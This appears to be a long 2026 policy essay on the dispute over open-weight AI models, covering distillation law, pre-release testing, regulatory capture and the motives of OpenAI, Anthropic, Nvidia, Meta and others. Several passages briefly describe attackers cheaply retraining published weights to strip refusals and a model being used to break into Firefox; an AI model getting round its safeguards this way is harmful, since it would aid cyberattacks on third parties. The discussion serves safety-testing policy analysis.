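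Existing law gives closed developers limited help against distillation. Mishcon de Reya considers copyright, contract, unfair competition and trade secrets, and finds that none fits well. Breach of contract is usually the strongest claim, because customers accept a developer's terms of service. But those terms don't bind people who never agreed to them, so someone who only downloads a distilled model has probably not broken a contract with the original model's developer.

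Companies also struggle to enforce their own terms. Anthropic bans accounts that distil its models on an industrial scale, but PPC Land reports that it often identifies them only after they have extracted a lot, and that the operators use large numbers of fake accounts. This difficulty is a reasonable argument for government help against fraud, but a weaker one for treating distillation itself as theft, as the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, does when Chinese companies are involved.

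Supporters of open models told Axios that this approach could restrict even models whose developers had worked independently. An honest developer might find it hard to prove its innocence, because the web now contains a lot of text generated with closed models. A new model trained on web pages can pick up the same patterns even if its developer never queried those models.

A broad rule would also strengthen contracts that forbid customers to compete. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, an essay by a former member of Google's AI research team, complains that Anthropic restricted the use of Fable 5 to build competing language models. If breaking such a term became theft, the seller of a general-purpose tool could use the law to stop its customers from building a rival. Lawmakers could avoid this by targeting fake accounts and attempts to evade bans, while leaving ordinary distillation alone.

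David Sacks calls the closed developers' position hypocritical because they trained their own models on other people's work without asking. Masnick makes the same point and mentions the large settlement Anthropic paid to authors over pirated books. This criticism weakens the claim that distillation is theft more than it weakens the security argument, which is that distillation lets China get better models out of a limited supply of chips.

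### When does a safety test amount to a ban?

Masnick charges that Anthropic wants to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. Critics can make the same charge against mandatory testing if no strong open-weight model could pass. Whether any could pass depends on how the test works.

A hypothetical company wants to publish a new model's weights. A regulator gives the model 100 tasks in building cyberattacks and blocks its release if it completes more than 20. In one version of the test, the testers use the model as the company supplies it. It refuses most of the tasks, completes 5 and passes. In another version, the testers first spend a few hundred dollars retraining the model to remove the refusals, as an attacker could. It completes 40 tasks and fails, although the company submitted the same weights both times.

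The company could instead keep the weights and sell access. The testers could then try every known trick on the service but couldn't retrain the model, and they would also face the company's filters. Suppose they got it to complete 12 tasks. All the scores are invented:

| How the company releases the model | Tested as supplied | Tested after attempts to defeat the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 5 tasks: passes | 40 tasks: fails |
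| Closed service | 5 tasks: passes | 12 tasks: passes |

The stricter design would ban publishing this model but let the company sell it as a service. It is still the better safety test, because an attacker can cheaply remove a published model's refusals. An early version of California's SB 1047 took the stricter view. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it counted dangerous abilities even if they would appear only after retraining. It also required that the harm be significantly harder to cause without such a model.

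Testers would have to be just as thorough with closed models. If customers can retrain a model through the company's service, testers should try that too. The closed version's score of 12 also depends on nobody stealing the weights.

A strict test wouldn't stop all open releases, since gpt-oss passed OpenAI's own version of such a test in 2025. But a fixed limit would block more models as they improved. Unless developers learn to remove dangerous abilities without damaging the rest of a model, the test would eventually limit how capable openly published models could be, leaving the market for more capable models to developers of closed models.

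The choice of limit can therefore matter as much as the treatment of safeguards. If people can already download a model that completes 38 of the tasks, blocking one that completes 40 adds little safety and mainly protects closed competitors. But if regulators raise the limit to match whatever is already public, one careless release loosens the rule for everyone. The Frontier Act sets no score. Its outside assessors would judge whether, given the developer's precautions, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An open-weight developer could count wider access among those benefits, though two assessors might easily weigh the benefits differently.

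Those assessors would need a federal licence and would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, although the developer would still choose which to hire. Independence matters because closed developers have the most experience in testing for these dangers and also gain if an open-weight competitor fails. A failure would also be harder for an open-weight developer to fix, because it would have to change the model itself, while a closed developer could add a filter and try again.

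Weights published abroad are the hardest problem, and they are why Amodei wants testing to be global. The Frontier Act covers developers in "interstate or foreign commerce", which might include a Chinese company with American customers, but it would be hard to collect a fine from a company with few American assets. If regulators ignored foreign weights, the test would mostly exclude American open-weight developers. If they barred American businesses from using untested foreign weights, closed American developers would face less competition at home, and criminals would still download the weights.

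Fierce Network reports that China's commerce ministry is considering export controls on model weights. Foreign customers could then use the models only through Chinese companies' hosted services.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is about motives as well as effects. He wrote in July that the leading closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition".

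Size thresholds can keep compliance costs from shutting out small developers. SB 53 and the Frontier Act put their heaviest duties on large companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and a small rival would pay much less or nothing. But thresholds don't help when a rule is harder on one way of releasing a model than on another. Meta and Anthropic could pay for the same test equally easily, yet only the company that wanted to publish its model's weights would have to pass it with the safeguards removed.

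Amodei's proposal would also exempt weaker models. Mishcon de Reya calls this "the right structure" but thinks AI companies shouldn't set the thresholds alone. The exemption would protect most university projects and start-ups, but not an open-weight model close to the frontier, which is the kind most likely to take customers from closed developers.

Supporters of testing can also answer that a model may fail because it is dangerous. If publishing a model would make mass-casualty attacks much easier, preventing that is worth losing a competitor. The critics' argument is much stronger when the test is inaccurate, when an equally capable model is already public, or when a narrower restriction would give the same protection. A rule can exclude competitors whether or not its supporters intended it to, so these arguments don't establish whether Sacks is right about what the companies want.

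### A safe harbour for open weights

Developers of closed models want Congress to give them a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can legally cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes that any company using this protection should have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once those versions have passed independent risk evaluations.

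The institute, a New York think tank, argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are occasional and voluntary, so they are hard to plan around. Low prices also attract users. Anyone with servers can host an open-weight model, so competition among hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Regular American releases would bring the same competition to models that people in the United States may trust more.

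Under the proposal, companies that wanted a legal favour would have to strengthen their competitors in return, which reverses the usual worry about capture. But the outcome still depends on how strict the evaluation is. The law could push companies into publishing dangerous weights if the test is lenient, while a strict test might let a company enjoy the antitrust protection and publish only weak models, or none. Congress could end the protection for companies that published nothing useful, but it would then have to define "capable" and keep the definition up to date.

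The bargain may also be unattractive to the companies. The institute says they keep even their older models closed partly because they fear distillation. The proposal would give them more freedom to fight distillation together, but once they published a model, anyone could distil it without an account that the company could ban.

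## How can an outsider judge the motives behind a safety argument?

Outsiders can't directly observe what a company wants from a safety rule, but they can reason about it. They can use the same method for a laboratory that warns against open weights and a chip maker that praises them.

### Three separate questions

Suppose a company says that a new open-weight model could help people build biological weapons, and asks for a law requiring tests before release. A listener has three things to decide:

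- Is the claim true?
- Is the proposed law a good one?
- Why is the company saying this?

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Whether a model can help someone make a weapon depends on the model, not on who warns about it. Closed developers gain if people think a model's weights are too dangerous to publish, and Nvidia gains if people think they aren't. One of those two claims must be true, so a listener who rejected both as biased would be wrong about one of them.

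Motive matters little when outsiders can check the evidence. Epoch AI explained how it used GLM-5.3 to break into Firefox, so a sceptic with enough money could try the same thing. But METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring came partly from examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report. The public has to take someone's word about those examples, and that person's motives are a good reason to trust them more or less. Lawmakers are often in the same position. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that the dominant technology companies they turn to for expertise are "not disinterested".

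### Putting numbers on sincerity

Call a company sincere if it would ask for a restriction even if it gained nothing from it. An outsider with no idea whether a company is sincere can start at even odds, or 50%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, then gives

new odds = old odds × (chance that a sincere company would do this ÷ chance that an insincere company would)

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is sincere about safety. Any company can announce that it cares about safety, and if sincere and insincere companies are equally likely to do so, the announcement should leave the estimate at 50%. If the company instead does something that a sincere company is ten times as likely to do, the odds that it is sincere become 10 to 1, and the estimate rises to 10/11, or about 91%.

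| Starting estimate that the company is sincere | After an act equally likely from both | After an act twice as likely from a sincere company | After an act ten times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 33% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% | 98% |

A critic and an admirer can therefore see the same act, both update their estimates correctly, and still disagree. An act can also be evidence of insincerity. If an insincere company is ten times as likely as a sincere one to do something, seeing a company do it lowers a 50% estimate of its sincerity to 9%.

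Two independent acts that each multiply the odds that a company is sincere by ten would raise the probability from 50% to 99%. But the acts are independent only if an insincere company that had already done the first would still be unlikely to do the second. Three pledges from the same publicity campaign are little better evidence than one.

A company's sincerity is also weaker evidence that its warning is true than one might expect. Suppose half of all new models are dangerous. A sincere company warns about 90% of the dangerous ones and, because it is nervous, 30% of the harmless ones. An insincere company warns about every model that a rival publishes. If the listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the company is sincere, its warning raises the chance that the model is dangerous from 50% to 59%. If the listener is 91% sure that the company is sincere, the warning raises it to 71%, and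 if the listener is certain, to 75%. An alarming result from an independent test would raise the chance from 50% to 91% if such results were ten times as likely for dangerous models as for harmless ones, whatever anyone's motives. The numbers are invented, but they are a reason to think that testing the model is usually a better use of effort than working out what the company believes.

### When talk is cheap

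Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it neither directly helps nor harms the speaker. Such statements can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of an employer deciding whether to give Sally a demanding job or an easy one. If she would be bored in the easy job with high ability and would struggle in the demanding one with low ability, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from her claim to be able.

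Most disputes fall between these cases. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's can still convey rough information. Suppose a company knows how dangerous a model is on a scale from 0 to 1, and every value is equally likely. The public matches its precautions to the average danger that the company's statement implies. The company wants precautions 0.1 stricter than the danger warrants, perhaps because stricter precautions burden its rivals.

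The public can't rely on exact figures, because the company would inflate them. But it can believe a statement that the danger is above or below 0.3. "Below" leads to precautions of 0.15, and "above" to precautions of 0.65. A company that knows the danger is exactly 0.3 wants precautions of 0.4, halfway between the two, so it doesn't care which it says. It prefers to say "below" if the danger is lower and "above" if it is higher, so it never gains by lying. If the company wanted precautions that were too strict by 0.25 or more, nothing it said would be informative.

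An outsider can ask how far the speaker's interests differ from the listener's, and in which direction. Farrell and Rabin suggest starting from a statement's ordinary meaning and then asking, "Why would she want me to think that?" A statement is most persuasive when the speaker would have preferred to say the opposite, as when a chip maker calls an open-weight model too dangerous to publish.

### Costly signals

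Actions can be more convincing than statements if an insincere party would lose too much by imitating them. In the classic model, from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), an employer can't tell which applicants will produce work worth 2 and which will produce work worth 1. A unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones only 0.5, counting effort as well as money.

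Suppose an employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Those 1.5 units would cost a less productive applicant 1.5, which is more than the extra pay, but they cost a more productive applicant only 0.75. Only the more productive applicants get the education, so the employer can tell who they are, even though in this example the education teaches nothing useful. If 1.5 units cost everyone 0.75, everyone would get them and the employer couldn't tell the applicants apart.

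A signal helps an outsider tell sincere companies from insincere ones only if sending it is a smaller overall loss for the sincere ones. Two companies might lose the same revenue by delaying a model for six months, but a sincere one also values the harm it may have prevented, so its overall loss is smaller. An insincere company might delay too if it expected the gesture to help pass a law that would cripple its rivals. Spence notes more generally that any other returns from a signal have to be counted along with the main reward.

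Signalling can also be wasteful. If the two groups are equally large and nobody can signal, the employer pays everyone the average of 1.5. With the education requirement, the less productive applicants get 1 and the more productive ones keep 1.25 after paying for their education, so both groups are worse off. Similarly, if the public trusts only companies that withhold models, companies may withhold useful, harmless ones to earn that trust.

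CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the idea to AI. It defines costly signals more broadly, as statements or actions that will harm the sender if it fails to follow through, and distinguishes four kinds. For each kind, the table adds a way an insincere company could send the signal with little to lose.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example | How to make it cheap |
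|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | When it breaks a public promise | A commitment to test models | Word the promise so vaguely that nobody can prove a breach |
| Sunk cost | At the start | Building test facilities | Build facilities that its products need anyway |
| Instalment cost | In later years | Continuing verification of AI systems | Stop when public attention moves on |
| Reducible cost | At the start, though it may recover the money | Investing in models that people can interpret more easily | Choose research that also attracts customers |

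### Bootleggers and Baptists

Sincere and self-interested parties can want the same law. Bruce Yandle, an economist who reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s, expected companies to welcome his efforts to remove costly rules, but some were afraid he would succeed. His paper *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this using laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support the laws because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support them because they sell alcohol illegally while the legal sellers are closed. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and regulators like it because it is easy to administer.

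In the dispute over open weights, people who fear a catastrophe are the Baptists, and closed developers could be the bootleggers. The other side has a similar coalition of researchers who value free inquiry and companies that sell chips. A single company can contain both types, since its safety and sales staff may support the same rule for different reasons.

Such coalitions tend to last. Yandle argues that a rule usually results from a hard political struggle, so those who won it will defend it. The moral argument may change while the commercial interest stays the same. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a later review of the theory by another economist with government experience, finds that the arguments that win vary greatly between administrations. A company that wants to restrict its competitors might therefore warn one government about catastrophe and another about competition with China.

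Yandle's theory explains how a rule attracts support, but it can't show that the rule is bad. The Baptists may be right about alcohol even if the bootleggers agree with them. Details on which the two groups would disagree reveal more about motives. A crackdown on illegal sales would please the Baptists and ruin the bootleggers, so anyone who supports Sunday closing but opposes the crackdown is probably not motivated by morality.

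### What would prove regulatory capture?

A company's motive isn't enough to show that it has captured a regulator, and neither is the fact that it benefits from a rule. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, quote a character in a P. D. James novel: "Every death was a suspicious death if one looked only at motive." Almost any regulation makes some companies better off, so a search for winners nearly always finds one. They set three requirements for a claim of capture:

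1. It must state what the public interest is, in a form that others can challenge and show to be wrong.
2. It must show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. It must show that the industry acted with the intention of causing this shift, and that its efforts plausibly caused a significant part of it.

Even a revealing private document may not meet this standard. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He predicted that the commission would increasingly take the railways' view and protect them from harsher laws. Scholars have often cited the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one interested observer expected, not what the commission did. Similarly, a leaked email in which an AI executive hoped that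 a safety law would hurt open-weight rivals would be strong evidence about that executive's motives, but it wouldn't show that the law was bad or that the executive had caused it.

Carpenter and Moss say the best American candidate for capture is the airline regulator, which limited entry into the industry until Congress abolished the agency. Even in that case, they consider proof of the third requirement elusive. They accept that their standard will miss some real cases because they think people currently diagnose capture too often.

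Capture can also weaken rules. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, and think it has been the more plausible worry in recent decades. An open-weight developer that talked lawmakers out of a needed safety test could be guilty of it, so either side can accuse the other of capture. In what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, an industry has made a rule worse, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. The right response is then to repair the rule, so proof that Anthropic had bent a testing law in its favour wouldn't by itself be a reason to repeal the law.

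Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent. Executives who sincerely believe that what is good for their company is good for the world could badly distort a rule without meaning to harm anyone. This wouldn't be capture by that definition, though the public would be no better off for the executives' good faith. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the term more loosely, noting that the process "need not be a corrupt one".

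### What policy experts have seen

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked people close to American AI policy how companies influence it. They held 17 anonymous interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics, and experts at American, EU and British civil-society groups. The researchers didn't approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

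| Channel of influence | What it means | Interviews that identified it as important, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing research through money, jobs and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding or selecting what officials learn | 9 |
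| Status | Benefiting from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing coverage through sponsorship and relationships | 7 |

Most interviewees didn't think companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about the industry's influence. Most feared capture would lead to weak rules or none, which is the opposite of Sacks's complaint. Only three discussed using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted it applied. One said AI developers hadn't yet commercialised their products, and the other said regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs billions of dollars. The first reason is now out of date, and the second applies to companies that train frontier models but not to those that build on published weights.

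The interviewees gave several reasons why companies sometimes ask for regulation. Some may sincerely put public safety first. Others may want rivals to bear costs they already bear themselves, or may see a political advantage when a competitor is doing something unpopular. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of some accusations of regulatory capture, because companies make them when it suits them.

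The study helps identify what to look for, but it can't measure how much influence companies have. The sample was small and not random, the list may have prompted some answers, and the interviews took place more than two years before the July dispute over open weights.

In a larger study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used AI models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses supplied less evidence, while those from universities, government bodies and civil-society groups cited more research and law. This is a reason to doubt that companies capture regulators by flooding them with technical material, at least through public comments alone. But the researchers left out reports attached to comments, which may have contained some of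 the companies' evidence, and they counted sources without judging whether they supported the argument. The study also didn't cover the private meetings that Wei and colleagues' interviewees described.

### Six tests

An outsider who wants to judge a speaker's motives can ask six questions. None is decisive, and each can mislead.

1. Did the view precede the interest? People who held a view before they could profit from it probably didn't adopt it for the money. But a company can recruit and promote people who already hold convenient views. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described companies supporting people who "genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs". Each of these people is sincere, while the company's interest determines who gets heard. Interest can also protect a belief that began honestly, because people look less hard for reasons to change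 their minds when their fortune depends on not finding any. A new view, on the other hand, may just be a response to new evidence.

2. Does the rule bind its author? A company that asks for a duty on itself has given some evidence of good faith. The evidence is weak if the company already does what the rule requires or if the rule costs its rivals much more. A rule that binds only others isn't necessarily suspect, since they may be the only ones doing something dangerous.

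3. Do private lobbying and public statements agree? Wei and colleagues cite press reports that many companies supported AI regulation in public but were much less supportive in private. A large gap of this kind is strong evidence of insincerity. A small one may only mean that a company supports a bill's purpose and honestly objects to a clause. Outsiders also learn about private lobbying mostly from disclosure records and leaks, and whoever leaks a document chooses which one. A company that is openly selfish would pass this test easily.

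4. Was a real cost paid? Giving up revenue is better evidence than making a promise, but outsiders rarely see what the company got in return. Delaying a product costs little if it wasn't ready, or if the company lacked the chips to serve more customers. Even a large sacrifice shows only that someone believes a claim strongly, and people have made large sacrifices for false beliefs.

5. Can outsiders check the evidence? If they can, motives matter much less. A speaker can still mislead with accurate evidence by publishing only the favourable part. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a class of models in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie. In that situation, when a company is known to have run ten tests and publishes three, the missing seven deserve suspicion. Secrecy can also be legitimate, since nobody should publish instructions for making a pathogen.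 A company with nothing to hide could then show the evidence to a reviewer it doesn't control.

6. Would the speaker accept a remedy that gives it no advantage? A closed developer could support limits on its own internal use of dangerous models, and a chip maker could support tests that might stop releases that would sell more chips. Agreement costs nothing if the remedy has no chance of becoming law, so it means more when the speaker spends money or political influence to get it passed. A refusal may be honest too, because the remedy that favours nobody may also protect people less.

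## What does the conduct of each side show about its motives?

OpenAI has the longest public record of any party to the dispute, partly because a lawsuit made its founders' emails public. Outsiders know much less about what Nvidia, the investors and the Chinese developers say in private, so their clean records may only mean that nobody has leaked anything.

### OpenAI

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI had presented itself as a laboratory that would share its work, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk and two other founders that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He argued on safety grounds that if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe one. Musk replied "Yup" to the email, which also said that sharing was still right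 for the time being because it helped with recruitment.

Sutskever wrote the email when OpenAI was a non-profit with nothing to sell, so he can't have invented the argument to protect ChatGPT. But the founders' private and public positions seem to have differed, because they were recruiting people with a promise that at least some of them expected to drop. OpenAI chose to publish the email in March 2024 to rebut a lawsuit by Musk, so the email isn't a random sample of what the founders wrote.

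OpenAI's requests for regulation have changed several times. Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. A month later Time magazine, citing documents it had obtained from the European Commission, reported that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act. The company had told officials in a September 2022 paper that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, a label that would have brought strict legal duties. OpenAI said officials had asked for its views. The two positions are compatible, since someone can want licences for future frontier models and still think GPT-3 harmless. But Altman told senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous", and in September 2026 his company asked Congress for tests that a model must pass before release.

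New evidence that models had become much better at hacking can explain the last change, but the earlier change is harder to explain this way because models were also getting stronger between 2023 and 2025. The political climate fits all three positions better. Congress was curious about regulation in 2023, the new administration was hostile to it in 2025, and the public was alarmed in 2026.

The company's open releases also followed moves by its competitors. In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek published a strong reasoning model, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. That August, OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, its first language models with published weights since GPT-2. It tested what an attacker could turn them into before releasing them, and it published its method, which counts in its favour. OpenAI gave up little by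 releasing them because it was selling better models at the time. It gave up even less when it belatedly signed the July 2026 letter, because signing imposed no duties.

### Anthropic

Two of Anthropic's founders wanted limits on access years before they had a company to protect. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei co-wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a study of how criminals and states might misuse AI, with 24 others. It recommended that researchers consider assessing risks before publication and licensing access to some systems centrally. Both men worked at OpenAI at the time, when it was still a non-profit, and they founded Anthropic with others in 2021. Anthropic also did not release its first model when it was a small company behind its rivals. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research. That November, OpenAI released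 ChatGPT and took most of the consumer market.

In hindsight that delay was extremely expensive, but it is a weaker signal of motive than the loss suggests. A signal's strength depends on the cost the sender expects, and few people in 2022 expected a chatbot to become so popular. The cost of withholding Claude Mythos Preview is hard to estimate, and Anthropic hasn't published a figure for the revenue it gave up. It sold a model of the same class two months later, so it lost only two months of sales. It was also short of chips and might not have been able to serve many more customers, and the announcement brought it a lot of publicity.

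In February 2026, Anthropic made a clearer sacrifice over a different issue when it refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and declared the company a supply-chain risk. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have agreed to those uses. The refusal is evidence that Anthropic takes some abuses of power seriously, but it is not evidence of why the company keeps its weights private.

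Anthropic's record on binding itself is mixed. It supports laws that apply to it, and it has begun to give outside evaluators continuing access to its work. But in the same month as the dispute with the Defense Department, it weakened a 2023 promise not to train models above certain danger levels until it had adequate safeguards. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it made little sense to keep such a commitment alone while competitors pressed ahead. He may be right about the strategy, but a promise to stop is only meaningful if the company keeps it when stopping would put it at a disadvantage, and Anthropic had known from the start that it would have competitors. The six-week training delay that Amodei announced in November shows that the company will still slow down when it chooses to.

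Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model, even an old one, whereas Musk's company xAI has published the weights of older Grok models. The danger of misuse can't be Anthropic's whole reason, because Claude 2, from 2023, is far weaker than models anyone can now download, and releasing it would add almost no risk. Anthropic could have other respectable reasons. Old weights might reveal training methods that help rivals catch up, and a closer race worries people who fear losing control of AI. But that reason is hard to separate from ordinary protection of trade secrets. Publishing retired models would be an easy way for Anthropic to show that it withholds weights because of the danger.

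In a leaked memo to staff, which Wired obtained in July 2025, Amodei explained that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states, although this would probably enrich dictators. He disliked the decision but made it because he thought the company couldn't stay at the frontier without the money. The memo matches his public worries about authoritarian power, but it also shows that he gave more weight to staying at the frontier.

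### Nvidia and its chief executive

Nvidia supports open models partly because they give it more buyers for its chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, also had a reason to praise Chinese open models, because Nvidia wants to sell more chips in China. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, recalls that Huang had called Chinese open models "excellent" and had said that China would win the AI race. In a speech in Shanghai a week before Huang shared the open letter, President Xi Jinping had praised openness in AI and attacked the overuse of national-security arguments. These facts don't make Huang wrong, but they were awkward for a letter about American leadership.

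Huang's company, Nvidia, has conflicting interests. Henriques (2026), in *Chipping away at the myth of the indispensable company*, reports that Nvidia's equity stakes grew under Huang from about $7 billion to $99 billion, and that Nvidia conditionally guaranteed up to $105 billion in leases for an OpenAI campus in Ohio. Nvidia would therefore lose money if open models ruined OpenAI. Its support for open models could be sincere, since it puts some of its own investments at risk, or it could be a hedge by a supplier that profits whichever side wins. A hedge seems more likely, because chip sales rise with total AI use.

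Nvidia has spent money supporting openness by training and publishing its own Nemotron models, but it has been less open where openness would hurt its business. CUDA, the software that ties many AI developers to Nvidia's chips, remains largely proprietary, and its licence terms restrict people from using it to make programs run on rival chips. Both practices are in tension with a principled belief in shared foundations.

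The open-model movement briefly lost Huang in November, when Nvidia announced that he had resigned as president, chief executive and director with immediate effect. The announcement followed press reports about his private life that raised national-security concerns. On 14 November, Lambert called this a major setback for American open models. Lambert said Huang had been "flooding the zone with funding" and had used his influence in Washington to stop trouble early. Lambert expected the funding to stop because Nvidia would concentrate on its customers and its own stability.

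Nobody found out whether he was right. On 23 November Nvidia's board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang, less than two weeks after he resigned and only days after its chair had said it didn't intend to. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the board relied on advice from senior US government officials that Huang posed no security risk. President Trump took credit for the decision. Nvidia's internal investigation continues, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, has reportedly opened a civil inquiry into the company's disclosures.

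Though brief, the episode suggests that relying on one sponsor is risky. A well-informed supporter of open models thought that a change of chief executive at Nvidia could end much of their American funding. Nvidia's interests hadn't changed, which suggests that the funding depended more on Huang's enthusiasm. A business that plans to build on American open-weight models for years should take that into account. Huang also owes the administration a political favor for his return. There is no public sign that it has asked him for anything, but his advocacy in Washington is now harder to read as independent.

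### Meta, investors and Chinese developers

Meta was for a time the best-known Western publisher of model weights. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, so giving Llama away didn't undercut its revenue. He also said he never wanted to depend on a rival's platform again, as Meta had depended on Apple's. These reasons were commendably frank, and they implied that Meta's policy would change once it wanted revenue from its models or had one good enough to be worth keeping to itself.

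Meta's position changed within two years. In July 2025, while he was spending heavily on a new superintelligence laboratory, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because of new safety concerns. In April 2026 Meta launched its next important model, Muse Spark, as a closed model. Three months later it signed the letter in defence of open weights. Anyone who treats OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety arguments as a cover for commercial interests has as much reason to treat Zuckerberg's the same way, since the timing is at least as suspicious.

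Even Llama came with restrictions aimed at competitors. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission to use it, and until mid-2024 the licence forbade using Llama's outputs to improve other language models. Meta had banned the kind of distillation that it later defended by signing the letter.

The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz profits when start-ups can build on cheap models. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen argued against restriction early, using Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). Six months later his firm led an investment in Mistral, the French open-weight developer. The order of events proves little, because the firm already owned shares in many companies that new rules might have burdened. It has also invested in OpenAI, so, like Nvidia, it would survive whichever side won.

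Chinese developers have been fairly candid about why they publish model weights. According to Uren, Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, said in November 2025 that his company did so to contribute to research and to gain acceptance abroad. Li thought it "necessary to be open right now for people to use our models". "Right now" suggests that Z.ai could stop publishing weights once foreign customers trust it. Alibaba has already kept some of its largest Qwen models closed while publishing smaller ones. Uren also doubts that the Chinese government will remain comfortable with companies publishing models whose safeguards anyone can remove. If it imposes export controls, these companies will have to stop publishing their models, whatever they believe about openness.

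### Did the leading laboratories lobby for a ban?

In July, according to Uren, Axios cited a source it described as close to the Trump administration, who said that the leading laboratories, or groups allied with them, pressed officials for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. The claim would be damaging if true. If the practice began when Trump took office in January 2025, that would mean three to six attempts in 18 months.

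The claim rests on one anonymous person. Its wording, "leading AI labs or their allies", could cover OpenAI's chief lobbyist or an independent safety group that happens to agree with Anthropic. The source may also have had a reason to make the laboratories look bad. Some people close to the administration openly criticized the closed developers, and the claim appeared just as officials were arguing over what to do about Kimi K3. A source with that motive might make the claim whether or not it was true, so it should change an outsider's opinion only slightly.

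Amodei's statement that Anthropic never advocated a ban is evidence against the claim. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that he agrees with Nvidia on that narrow question. His denial is specific enough that a single leaked memo could disprove it, so he has a reason to be careful. But it covers only Anthropic, and a company could truthfully say the same after lobbying for sanctions, testing rules or duties that open-weight developers can't meet.

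In its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI suggested prohibiting the use of some Chinese-made models that create privacy and security risks. After press coverage, it said that it wanted conditions on which countries could buy American computing power, and did not want to restrict people who use models like DeepSeek's. OpenAI and a hostile official could therefore honestly disagree about whether the company had lobbied for a ban, because they could mean different things by the word.

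Lobbying disclosures can't show whether the laboratories asked for a ban, because American companies must name the subjects and the parts of government they lobbied but needn't say what they asked for. Notes of the meetings or a second, named source would help. If the laboratories asked for a ban, they hadn't succeeded by August. Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026) cites two sources who said the administration had told leading AI companies that it would not run such tests. CAISI nevertheless tested GLM-5.3 after its release, so the officials may have meant only tests before release. Either way, the claim falls short of Carpenter and Moss's standard for regulatory capture, because policy hadn't shifted in the laboratories' favor.

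### Lobbyists and elections

The laboratories have become more active in Washington. OpenAI nearly doubled its lobbying spending in the first half of 2026 and Anthropic nearly tripled its own, according to a Financial Times report on federal filings, summarised by the Norwegian news site digi.no in *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. In the second quarter, Anthropic alone spent more than Nvidia, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. The older technology companies still spend more. Gold (2026) gives Meta's figure for the third quarter in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) also found a sharp rise among the major AI companies that quarter.

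| Company | Period in 2026 | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January to June | $2.22 million |
| Anthropic | January to June | $3.53 million |
| Microsoft | January to June | About $5 million |
| Google | January to June | About $6.5 million |
| Meta | July to September | $5.9 million |

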